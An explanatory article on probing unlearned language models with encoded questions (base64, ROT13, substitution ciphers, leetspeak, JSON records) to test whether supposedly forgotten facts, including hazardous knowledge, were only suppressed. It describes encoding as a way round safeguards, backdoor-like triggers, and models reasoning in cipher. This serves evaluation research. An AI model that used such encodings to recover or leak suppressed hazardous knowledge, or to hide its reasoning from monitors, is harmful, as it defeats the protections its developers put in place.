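# Questioning unlearned language models in ciphers, base64 and code formats

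## What does it mean to question an unlearned model in code or cipher?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. During training it learns facts, including some that its developers, or the people the facts concern, would rather it did not contain. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Researchers nearly always train and test unlearning on plainly worded text. In a test, they ask an ordinary question in English and check whether the model still gives the old answer. Questioning the model in code or cipher means asking the same question in another written form, such as with its letters scrambled or its words laid out as a database record, and checking for the old answer again.

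Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe the typical claimant as a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot answering questions about them. Copyright is another motive, since a rights holder may ask a developer to stop a model reproducing a song or a book. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that the rights holder does not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data enable the model to do this. When they selected the relevant documents by matching words or exact strings, the resulting unlearning was weak.

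For safety, the most important reason to use unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearning is safer because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have. If the knowledge is really gone, neither rewording a question nor writing it in code or cipher should recover it.

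### What unlearning changes

Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead of training it again from scratch without the offending text. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining as infeasible for models that take so much computing power to train. Unlearning methods need examples of what to lose and what to keep. The forget set contains texts or questions that express the knowledge to be lost, and the method trains on it. The retain set contains texts or questions on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

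Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built forget and retain sets around real events, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The forget set for that topic starts from 25 separate facts, including that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The retain set includes the year of Challenger's first flight, facts about the shuttle Columbia, the depth of Challenger Deep on the ocean floor, and the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

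Unlearning can damage a model's ability to handle a word as well as its knowledge of the event the word names, which makes the two hard to separate. Peleg and colleagues also trained on an older data set in which the word "Challenger" occurred only in the material to be forgotten. Five of the six methods they tried, all but their own, produced models that could not say which letter of the word is the first to appear a second time (L).

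The model as it was just before unlearning is the base model, and what comes out afterwards is the unlearned model. The standard for both is the retrained model, trained without the forget set, in which the knowledge is absent because it never went in. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, turn this standard into a definition. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, Θ′ for the unlearned model and Θ_R for a model trained on D without F. Unlearning succeeds if

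Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Training involves chance, so the same data can yield slightly different models. L is the distribution over those models, Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between two distributions, and τ is the largest distance tolerated. In exact unlearning, the two distributions are identical. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for work that aims at this guarantee and call everything else suppression, editing or alignment. Most researchers use the word more loosely, often with no retrained model to compare against.

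### Suppressed or removed

Suppressed knowledge is still in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but ordinary questions don't bring it out. After removal, the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so no way of asking can bring it out. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, where the knowledge is weakened and partly recoverable. It classifies most gradient-based methods, which adjust the weights step by step to raise or lower a score, as suppression.

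An unlearned model may say it does not know how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A model without the fact would give this reply, but so would one that still held the fact and had learned to decline questions of this kind. More questions of the same kind cannot distinguish the two models, since both would fail them all. If guessing and hints are ruled out, a correct answer to a differently posed question shows that the fact was only suppressed, but no number of failures proves that it was removed. A lower score is also not always better. Yoon and colleagues note that a model retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses every question can score as more forgetful than the retrained one.

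Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a model that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model scored 77% below the original on the developers' own measure, which rated how much Potter material appeared when the model continued a passage. But it did better than the original on short trivia questions about the books. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the measure overstated how well the method worked, because the developers had trained the model to avoid terms peculiar to the books, and the measure checked for those terms.

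Peleg and colleagues found a similar gap on the Challenger facts, using a small open model from Meta's Llama family. They counted a fact as still known if any of several rewordings drew it out. After unlearning with a method called RMU on the older data set, direct questions drew out 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, raised the share to 80%. Reverse questions, which supply the fact and ask for the event, drew out all of the facts. This last figure is the weakest of the three because a question about which shuttle broke apart has few possible answers.

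Supplying the opening words of an answer is sometimes enough to make an unlearned model reveal the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an unlearned model that was asked for the full name of an invented author. When the experimenters supplied the start of the reply ("The full name of the fictitious author ... is"), the leakage rate was about 0.9. Training had mostly suppressed the usual sentence and left the name intact.

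Changing a model's weights through further training also suggests that unlearning can leave knowledge in place. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had been unlearned on hazardous biology with RMU. The model answered 29.9% of four-choice questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After further training on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, against 64.4% for the base model. Feng and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that further training can itself teach a model things about a test, but they too read this case as a sign of weak unlearning.

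### Methods and benchmarks

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) groups twelve current unlearning methods by what each does to the model.

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, raising the model's error on the forget text until that text becomes improbable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant that treats the forget answers as responses to avoid, and researchers devised it because plain gradient ascent tends to wreck the model.
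- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and pushes them in a random direction whenever the model reads forget text.
- Refusal training teaches the model to meet questions on the topic with a stock reply. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the example "I cannot provide information on that."

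All of them learn from examples in ordinary writing. Fan and colleagues describe their forget set as plaintext biosecurity knowledge and their retain set as general encyclopedia text.

The common benchmarks for comparing unlearning methods differ in what they can establish. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers teach a model about all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors are invented, the model could not have learned the facts from anything else in its training data. Researchers then compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried came close to matching that model.

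WMDP, a benchmark from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge and leave out its most sensitive details. A good unlearning method should lower a model's score towards chance without reducing its general ability. Li and colleagues introduced the unlearning method RMU alongside the benchmark.

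RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, targets 200 famous real people and provides only their names, with no forget texts to train on. More than half of its 13,131 test questions about the targets are adversarial, using devices such as role play and reversed questions. Jin and colleagues found that unlearned models revealed more about the targets in response to adversarial questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences than to plain questions.

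Yoon and colleagues point out that neither WMDP nor RWKU uses a retrained model, so a good score on either is evidence only of suppression. They add that several later papers use TOFU without its main advantage, the retrained model.

*Position* (2024), an earlier critique of unlearning benchmarks, assumed the mildest questioner it considered reasonable. It excluded any query that is not coherent in a natural language, including queries with altered characters, so ciphers and base64 fall outside its scope. Simple English questions were still enough to bring out supposedly forgotten answers.

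### One fact in several spellings

An encoding is a reversible rewriting of the characters of a text. The information stays the same and anyone who knows the rule can get the original back. Here is one harmless word under four rules:

| Encoding | "Challenger" becomes |
|---|---|
| Base64 | Q2hhbGxlbmdlcg== |
| ROT13 | Punyyratre |
| Substitution cipher (keyboard order) | Eiqsstfutk |
| Leetspeak | Ch4ll3ng3r |

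Base64 is a piece of computing plumbing, made so that any data can travel through systems that expect text. A computer stores each letter of the word as a number of eight bits (zeros and ones). Base64 takes three letters at a time, strings their 24 bits together, and cuts them again into four groups of six. For "Cha" this goes as follows:

- The letters C, h and a have the numbers 67, 104 and 97, which in bits are 01000011, 01101000 and 01100001.
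- Cut into sixes, the same bits read 010000, 110110, 100001 and 100001, which are the numbers 16, 54, 33 and 33.
- The base64 alphabet assigns A to Z to the numbers 0 to 25, a to z to 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 to 52 to 61, and the signs + and / to 62 and 63. The four numbers therefore become Q, 2, h and h.

"Challenger" has ten letters, so one is left over after three rounds. Base64 fills out that letter's bits with zeros, which gives "cg", and adds two equals signs to complete the group of four. Because the cuts do not fall between letters, how a letter is encoded depends on its neighbours and its place in the group of three. Without the C, "hallenger" becomes "aGFsbGVuZ2Vy", which looks like a different word.

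ROT13 is much simpler. It moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so C becomes P and h becomes u. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying it twice restores the original. It leaves digits unchanged, so the 73 in this example stays 73 unless one writes the number out in words.

ROT13 is one of many substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with another according to a fixed table. Any rearrangement of the alphabet can serve as the table, so there are 26! possible tables, or about 4 × 10²⁶. The example above uses the order of the keys on an English keyboard, so a becomes q, b becomes w, c becomes e and so on. To decode the message, a reader needs the table or enough text to work it out from how often each letter occurs. The cipher preserves patterns such as repeated letters, so the double l in "Challenger" becomes ss.

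Leetspeak, a habit of early internet forums, replaces some letters with digits that resemble them, here 4 for a and 3 for e. It has no official table, but people can usually read it without one. It is strictly reversible only if the original text has no digits, which is a minor problem for a fact about 73 seconds because the 3 could be decoded as an e. Language models differ widely in which of these rules they can follow.

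A format shift is another kind of change. It alters the form of the task and leaves the words readable. The plain question is: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" The same request can take the form of a record in JSON, a common way of writing data as named fields, with the last field left empty for the model to complete:

```
{"shuttle": "Challenger", "year": 1986, "seconds_from_liftoff_to_breakup": }
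```

The record needs no decoding, but it does not look like a question, so a model whose unlearning only taught it to decline questions may treat it differently. A tester can also combine the two changes, for example by putting base64 inside the fields.

An experimenter who uses an encoding must also choose whether to encode the question, the reply or both. If only the question is encoded, the model might read "Ubj znal frpbaqf nsgre yvsgbss qvq gur Punyyratre oernx ncneg?" (ROT13) and reply "73" in plain text. It must decode the question before it can recall the answer, but the reply is still the string that training on the forget set taught it to avoid. If only the reply is encoded, the model reads the question in plain English and answers in base64, where 73 becomes "NzM=". The reply no longer looks like the one in the forget set, but the question still contains the words that a refusal-trained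 model learned to react to. If both are encoded, neither resembles the forget set, but the model must decode, recall and encode correctly, and a wrong answer may come from a failure at any step.

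## Why might forgetting learned on plain text fail on encoded text?

Forget and retain sets normally contain no base64 or ciphertext, so an encoded question tests how far the unlearning carries over to text unlike anything in either set. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for the broader problem of a model's abilities extending to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

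### What the training objective covers

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the usual objective as a sum of two losses, which training tries to make as small as possible. With a single weight α it reads:

Loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss, averaged over the forget set, is small when the model behaves as intended on those texts, for instance by giving the old answers a low probability. The retain loss, averaged over the retain set, is small when the model still behaves like the base model on those texts. The weight α sets how heavily the retain loss counts.

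In RMU, both losses concern the activations at one chosen layer. (A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the activations it gets from the layer below.) Write h(t) for the activations that the model in training produces at that layer for token t, and h₀(t) for those of the base model. Li and colleagues define the losses as follows:

Forget loss = average over tokens t in the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

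Retain loss = average over tokens t in the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The double bars with the 2 stand for squared distance. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how large the activations should become. Training thus pushes the activations for every token of forget text towards the same meaningless point and keeps those for retain text where they were. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggested that later layers have trouble processing very large activations from an early layer. Because training changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two below it, Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it.

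NPO works on the answers instead. For each forget question x with its old answer y, it compares π(y|x), the probability of the answer under the model in training, with π₀(y|x), its probability under the base model:

Forget loss = average over (x, y) in the forget set of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss falls as the old answer becomes less probable than it was, and flattens out once the answer is very improbable. As β approaches zero, the formula turns into plain gradient ascent, where the loss keeps falling without limit. Since x and y are both in plain text, the formula includes the probability of "73" after the question about the Challenger, but not the probability of "NzM=", the same number in base64.

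An encoded question that is in neither set does not contribute to the loss, so changing the model's behaviour on that question alone leaves the loss unchanged. For example, one unlearned model might produce noise whenever a text concerns the Challenger disaster, however the text is encoded, while another might produce noise only where the plain word "Challenger" occurs and otherwise behave like the base model. If the two models agree on every text in both sets, they have the same loss. Which one training produces depends on the base model's weights and on how the updates spread through them. Because all inputs share those weights, training on plain text will usually also change the model's behaviour on encoded text, but the objective does not determine how.

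Even in plain English, a model can reach a low training loss and still reveal what it was trained to forget. Peleg and colleagues trained a small Llama model to refuse questions about the Challenger disaster, using examples in which the refusal always came directly after the question. The training loss fell below one millionth, yet the model still revealed 12 of the 25 facts in response to new wordings and new types of question. When the training also taught the model to break off partway through the old answer and refuse, it revealed none of them.

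With the usual retain set, a model can also learn crude rules for separating forget text from retain text. Li and colleagues got better results from RMU when the two differed clearly in content, so they used general encyclopedia articles as the retain text and biology papers as the forget text. Many rules separate those two collections, including rules based on vocabulary alone.

### What an encoding does to the tokens

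A model receives text as tokens from a fixed list that reflects ordinary writing. A common word usually takes one token or a few, while a scrambled word matches few entries and breaks into more, shorter pieces. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) rewrote training transcripts in ROT13. The transcripts then took up more tokens, and Fang and Marks had to cut them off at 2,048 tokens.

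ROT13 turns "Challenger" into "Punyyratre" wherever the word occurs. A fixed string still marks the topic, although it is not a string that the forget set contains. In base64 there is no single string of this kind. Because the encoding works in groups of three characters, every word has three possible forms, depending on how many characters (counting spaces) come before it:

| Plain text | Whole text in base64 | Part determined by "Challenger" alone |
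|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Q2hhbGxlbmdlcg== | Q2hhbGxlbmdlc |
| The Challenger | VGhlIENoYWxsZW5nZXI= | NoYWxsZW5nZX |
| A Challenger | QSBDaGFsbGVuZ2Vy | DaGFsbGVuZ2Vy |

No two strings in the last column share more than two characters in a row. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, then splits each string at different points, and the neighbouring characters can shift those points again. A filter for "Challenger" in base64 would have to cover all of these token sequences, and training on plain text gives a model no chance to learn any of them.

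### Triggers tied to spelling

A change much smaller than a cipher can switch off the effect of RMU. Peleg and colleagues took the Llama model they had trained with RMU to forget the Challenger disaster and asked it ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". The model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote the word as "challenger", it gave plausible but often wrong answers. Asked which American company makes the muscle car called Challenger, it strung together phrases like "in the year", but with a lowercase c it correctly answered "Dodge". One of its wrong answers to the lowercase questions was that the Challenger Deep got its name from a ship called "The Deep Scout" (the ship was HMS Challenger).

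Peleg and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a filter for the capitalised token. The two spellings mean the same thing to a reader but give the model different tokens. A filter on the meaning would have treated both spellings alike and would not have affected the car or the ocean floor.

None of these were forget questions, though, so while the result shows that the noise depends on the spelling, it does not show that the model would output "73 seconds" if asked about the disaster in lower case.

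Questions that omit the name are more relevant evidence. Adding indirect questions increased the number of facts the RMU model revealed from one to 20 of the 25. With each of the other five methods, the increase was at most three facts. Peleg and colleagues then trained models with all the methods on a richer data set, which included reversed questions and harmless uses of the word "Challenger". With RMU, indirect questions still raised the share of facts revealed from 8% to 68%, so the weakness seems to come from the method at least as much as from the training data. But indirect questions differ from direct ones in more than the missing name, so the filter may not explain the whole increase.

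The other methods gave different results on the ten harmless questions. The NPO model rarely produced gibberish, but it mentioned the shuttle disaster unprompted in two answers. Gradient ascent with a retain loss gave badly degraded answers under both spellings. The sharp switch at the capital letter was therefore found only with RMU, and the finding rests on one model, one topic and ten questions.

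Dang and colleagues offer a general explanation based on backdoors, an idea from computer security. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding doctored examples to a model's training data, so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning does the same thing by accident. The forget set acts as the doctored data, its tokens become the trigger, and the response to the trigger is whatever the forget loss rewards, which for RMU is the random vector. The retain loss acts as a defence by training the model to behave normally on other text.

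To test this, they gave multiple-choice questions on general subjects to models that had been trained to unlearn biosecurity and cybersecurity texts. In each question they replaced one of the wrong options with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget texts. Changing a wrong option should hardly affect a model that knows the right one. Yet after RMU, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was 19.0% lower than the base model's. After six variants of preference-based unlearning, including NPO, it was between 27.8% and 58.4% lower. Raising c, the strength of RMU's push, lowered accuracy further, as expected if the push creates the trigger.

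The ranking of the methods is the reverse of what Peleg and colleagues saw, where the trigger word strongly affected models unlearned with RMU and barely affected those unlearned with NPO. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. One used questions about a single event and the other used large collections of technical text, and a multiple-choice score also counts errors that would not look like gibberish. In both experiments, a word from the forget set could disrupt harmless answers.

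It is less clear how much of the forgetting depends on single words. Dang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the activations on retain text during training, to make the model less sensitive to the trigger. With RMU, this recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, while scores on the hazardous questions stayed about as low as before. If one word caused all the suppression, weakening its effect should have brought back some of the forgotten answers. The suppression may depend on many words of a forget question together, or on the question's meaning.

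Encoding a forget question removes every forget word from it, which is the reverse of this experiment, where Dang and colleagues added a forget word to a harmless question. If the words alone trigger the suppression, the model should treat the encoded question as the base model would. It could then give the old answer, provided that the knowledge is still in the weights. Dang and colleagues believe that current methods hide knowledge there instead of erasing it.

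Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They treat knowledge as a network of links, such as the "born in" link from the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to the village of Rantzau, and argue that many methods leave the true link in place and add false ones beside it. To distinguish this from true unlearning, they measure the entropy of the model's answers, H = −Σ P(y) log P(y), where P(y) is the probability of answer y. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over many answers. After true unlearning, H should be about as high as in a model that never saw the fact. False links only move probability from the right answer to a few wrong ones, so H stays lower, and a question that rules out the wrong answers can still elicit the right one.

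Putting a question in cipher avoids the false links if they start from the spelling "Wattenbach", but not if they start from the model's concept of the man and the model still reaches that concept from the encoded text.

### The case for forgetting carrying over

There is a good argument that encoding a question should not help a model recover an unlearned answer. Hardly anyone has written about the Challenger disaster in ROT13, so a model that answers a ROT13 question about it with "73" must be using what it learned from plain text. To do that, it probably has to turn the cipher into the same internal pattern that the plain question produces, the concept of the disaster. If unlearning has damaged this pattern, or the path from it to the number, the model will fail to answer even if it decodes the question. The argument is even stronger if the model writes out the plain question before answering,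 because its context then contains the words that unlearning trained on.

Results from other languages give this some support. Peleg and colleagues tested models on forget questions in French and Spanish, along with role play and other tricks, none of which had occurred in training. Including these questions raised the share of recovered facts by at most two percentage points across five methods and three models. But RMU was not among the five, and names such as "Challenger" and "Britney Spears" look the same in French and Spanish, so a filter on names would still work in those languages but not on text encoded with a cipher.

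Li and colleagues report two results in RMU's favour, but both give limited evidence about encoded text. In the first, they ran an automatic search for inputs that would force a model to answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded on the base model in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried this on only one question from each of two subjects, and the questions remained in readable English, along with any trigger words. In the second, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did little better than guessing. However, the activations came from plain questions and RMU had already turned them into noise, so a filter that blocked only plain words would have given the same result.

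Checking whether cipher and plain text produce the same activations inside a model would give more direct evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one tool for this, the logit lens. A language model's last step turns its activations into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers, which shows which tokens score highest partway through the computation.

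Fang and Marks used the logit lens on a 70-billion-parameter model that reasons in ROT13. Prompting alone had failed to make open models do this, so they trained one on about 85,500 examples with the reasoning converted to cipher. They then asked it 50 questions that each took two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model answered in English after reasoning in ROT13, where it named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. Just before the model wrote a word in cipher, the logit lens showed the English word in the middle-to-late layers, most clearly around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks compare this to earlier findings on multilingual models, whose middle layers tend to represent every language in terms of the dominant one.

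For at least one cipher, then, a model can work with English words internally and convert them to cipher only near the end. This supports the view that encoded and plain text share concepts. The support is limited because the questions were in plain English, so the experiment mostly shows how a model writes cipher, not how it reads it. The training method may also have favoured the result, because Fang and Marks made only a small adjustment to a model that already reasoned in English, which they note may have kept most of its old activations intact. A model that learned a cipher another way might represent it differently.

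This finding also bears on encoded replies to plain questions. If an unlearning method stops the English word from forming inside the model, the model has nothing to convert into cipher, but if the method only makes the plain word improbable as output, the model may still produce the encoded word. Training with the NPO loss could have either effect.

### Silent and written-out decoding

The trigger account and the shared-concept account differ most clearly over silent decoding, where the model answers at once and its layers have to do all the decoding. Number the layers from the bottom. Let ℓ be the layer on which RMU acts, d the layer by which the encoded word has become the concept, and k the layer that retrieves the fact. The base model can answer silently only if d comes before k, because retrieving the fact requires the concept. RMU can react to the concept only if the concept has formed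 by layer ℓ. The old answer can therefore slip past RMU if

ℓ < d < k

If the model decodes the text sooner than this, the suppression engages. If it decodes later, even the base model cannot answer, so there is nothing to recover. This is a simplification, since decoding and retrieval probably both stretch over several layers, but it shows how each account could be right for different encodings. When a model reads an encoding almost as easily as English, it could reach the concept early enough for the suppression to block it, while a harder encoding could delay it enough to avoid the block.

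There is little evidence on where these layers lie. In one set of experiments, Dang and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, so most of the model lay above the edit. *ALICE* (2025) describes a neural network built only to solve substitution ciphers. Its early layers mainly identify single letters, common words appear in the middle layers, and a coherent sentence appears only in the deepest. If language models decode in the same order, d could well be greater than ℓ. But that network has to solve an unknown cipher from scratch, while a language model may have been trained on enough ROT13 to recognise common words almost immediately. Fang and Marks report layer 58 for writing cipher text, not reading it, so their result does not show where decoding happens. The formula does not apply to NPO and gradient ascent, because their losses do not target a particular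 layer.

When a model writes out the decoded question before answering, it no longer matters how deep in the network decoding happens. The model takes its own output as input, so the plain word "Challenger" passes through every layer, just as it would in a plain question. A filter on that word should then react. Suppression could also depend on something other than the words. For instance, refusal training may teach a model to decline when a user asks a plain question, but may not cover a plain question in the middle of the model's own reply.

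The table lists what each possibility predicts, assuming the base model answers the same encoded questions correctly when working in the same way, either silently or in writing.

| State of the knowledge | Silent decoding | Decoding written out first |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed by a filter on plain words | Recovery | No recovery |
| Suppressed only after a plain question from the user | Recovery | Recovery possible |
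| Suppressed at the level of the concept | No recovery if the concept forms early enough | No recovery |
| Removed | No recovery | No recovery |

The clearest sign of a filter on words would be a model that gives the forgotten answer when it decodes the question silently but not when it writes the decoded question out. A model that gives the answer in neither case is harder to interpret, since the bottom two rows of the table look alike. It may also have failed to decode the question, which a tester can check by measuring its decoding accuracy on harmless text. Writing the question out makes decoding easier, so the comparison is uneven in practice. Many models may be unable to decode a given cipher silently, and for them a tester can use only the right-hand column.

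With RMU, the written-out decoding could show where the suppression begins. If the unlearned model filters on the word "Challenger", it might decode "Ubj znal frpbaqf nsgre yvsgbss qvq gur Punyyratre oernx ncneg?" correctly as far as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger" and then produce gibberish, because the word it has just written triggers the filter. Gibberish from the first word would suggest poor decoding or general damage from the unlearning.

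## Which encodings can language models read, and how does this change with capability?

Suppose a tester asks about the Challenger in base64 and wants the reply in base64 too. The model has to turn the question back into English, recall the number 73, and write it as "NzM=". The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of these steps:

P(correct) = P(decode) × P(recall, once decoded) × P(write, once recalled)

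If a model decodes 90% of the questions, recalls the fact for 80% of those, and writes 70% of the recalled answers in the required form, it gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, of the questions right. Only the 0.8 depends on what the model knows. A tester who overlooked the other two factors would think the model had lost half of the facts, when it had lost a fifth. The first factor is close to 1 when the question is in plain text, and the last is close to 1 when the reply is in plain text.

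The formula is exact if each factor is conditional on the step before it. In practice, testers measure the factors separately, for instance by testing decoding on harmless text and recall on plain questions. Multiplying these measurements assumes that working with a cipher does not make recall harder. This is doubtful, because Guo and colleagues found in *All Code, No Thought* that models can lose much of their accuracy when they reason in ciphered text, even though they translate such text accurately into English.

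Mistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral AI, misread a base64 question in a test logged on Nicholas Carlini's website (*base64 qanda.py.TestBase64Thought mistral medium*). The question asked for the year after George Washington's birth, and the answer (1733) also had to be in base64. The model took the question to be "What is the base64 encoding of 'hello world'?" and gave a reply that decodes to "I am please to here." Because it misread the question, we can't tell from this test whether it knew when Washington was born.

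### From single characters to whole questions

The plain question about the Challenger is 62 characters long, counting spaces. If a model decodes each character correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other, it gets all n characters right with probability pⁿ. Small differences in p then make large differences to the result:

| Accuracy per character | Word of 10 characters intact | Question of 60 characters intact | Passage of 300 characters intact |
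|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 5% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 55% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

For small error rates, pⁿ is close to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of errors in the text. For a 60-character question, m is 3, 0.6 and 0.06 in successive rows of the table. A model that gets 95% of characters right will therefore seem unable to read base64 questions, while a somewhat better one will read most of them.

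Treating errors in different characters as independent is a poor approximation. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, had models decode harmless texts and scored each output's similarity to the original by the number of single-character edits between them. On the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter three places along the alphabet, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 93% similarity. If errors were independent at that rate, about 1% of 60-character texts would come out intact, but the model got 58% of its texts exactly right. Its errors must be concentrated in some of the texts. This is plausible, since a model that picks the wrong shift gets nearly every letter wrong, while one with the right shift can use the surrounding words to guess a doubtful letter.

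A model may also understand a question without decoding it perfectly, for example if it misreads only the word "after". But errors often fall on names, which matter most in a question about a particular fact. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, as one about "the construction of blue box9". The rest of the sentence was correct, and the output scored 70% for similarity. A forget question with this kind of error would still be fluent English, but it would be about the wrong subject.

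### Measured accuracy by cipher and model

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem encoded 501 texts, ranging from news headlines to Shakespeare, in each of nine ciphers. They did not tell the models which cipher they had used. The table gives the share of texts that each of seven models decoded exactly when the prompt contained an example of each cipher. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and Bacon's cipher replaces every letter with a group of five As and Bs.

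| Model | Caesar | Morse code | Atbash | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 95% | 90% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 56% | 28% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

No model exceeded 3% on the other five ciphers. Two of these, AES and RSA, are modern encryption methods, so failure on them is unsurprising. The other three are classical ciphers. Vigenère and Playfair depend on a keyword, and Rail Fence rearranges the letters.

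*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports how well five of these models decode harmless text: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. It describes a smaller set of 78 harmless texts, yet every score for the four ciphers in the table matches the earlier paper to two decimal places. The two sets of figures probably come from the same runs, so they should count as one measurement.

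Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, set a harder test. They wrote 262 texts that imitate private records, with an average length of 134 characters, and many contain names, dates and numbers that a reader cannot guess from context. One gives an invented man's date of birth and passport number. Each prompt included three examples of the cipher in question, and an answer counted only if every character was correct. On ROT13, the results were:

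- 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 60% for OpenAI's o1;
- 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 38% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 32% for DeepSeek-V3;
- between 0.4% and 2.7% for four open chat models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The models in the last group are far larger than those in most of the unlearning experiments described so far, but they still could not read the best-known cipher on the internet. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to decoding ability. Results also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4% on a shift of three in one benchmark and 55% on a shift of thirteen in the other. The ciphers differ, but so do the prompts, and three examples of the right cipher help more than one example among nine. Giving GPT-4o one example per cipher instead of none raised its accuracy on Caesar from 66% to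 90%. To find out whether an unlearned model could read a question, testers should measure decoding with the same kind of prompt they use in the test itself.

### Base64

*Base64Bench* (2025) tests only base64, using 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to random keys. Each model had to encode and decode all of them without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum got 65.8%. Counting answers at least 95% similar to the correct one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6%. Models with about 8 billion parameters were nearly useless at the task, and those with about 17 billion were starting to succeed.

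The strings each model could decode suggest how it does the task. Llama 3.1 8B decoded some common words but failed on random strings, as one would expect if it had memorised the base64 forms of frequent words. Memorised forms would be of limited use for a whole question, because a word has three base64 forms, depending on its position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 58% of the time, which no memorised list could explain. If errors were independent, its accuracy would be 99.6% per character, and it would decode a 60-character question perfectly 78% of the time, or probably more often, since ordinary English should be easier than random strings.

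Most of the models decoded better than they encoded. On the random strings of about 130 characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was 58% in decoding and 42% in encoding. The difference hardly matters for a reply as short as "NzM=", but if a tester wants a full sentence in base64, errors in encoding the reply could spoil more correct answers than errors in decoding the question.

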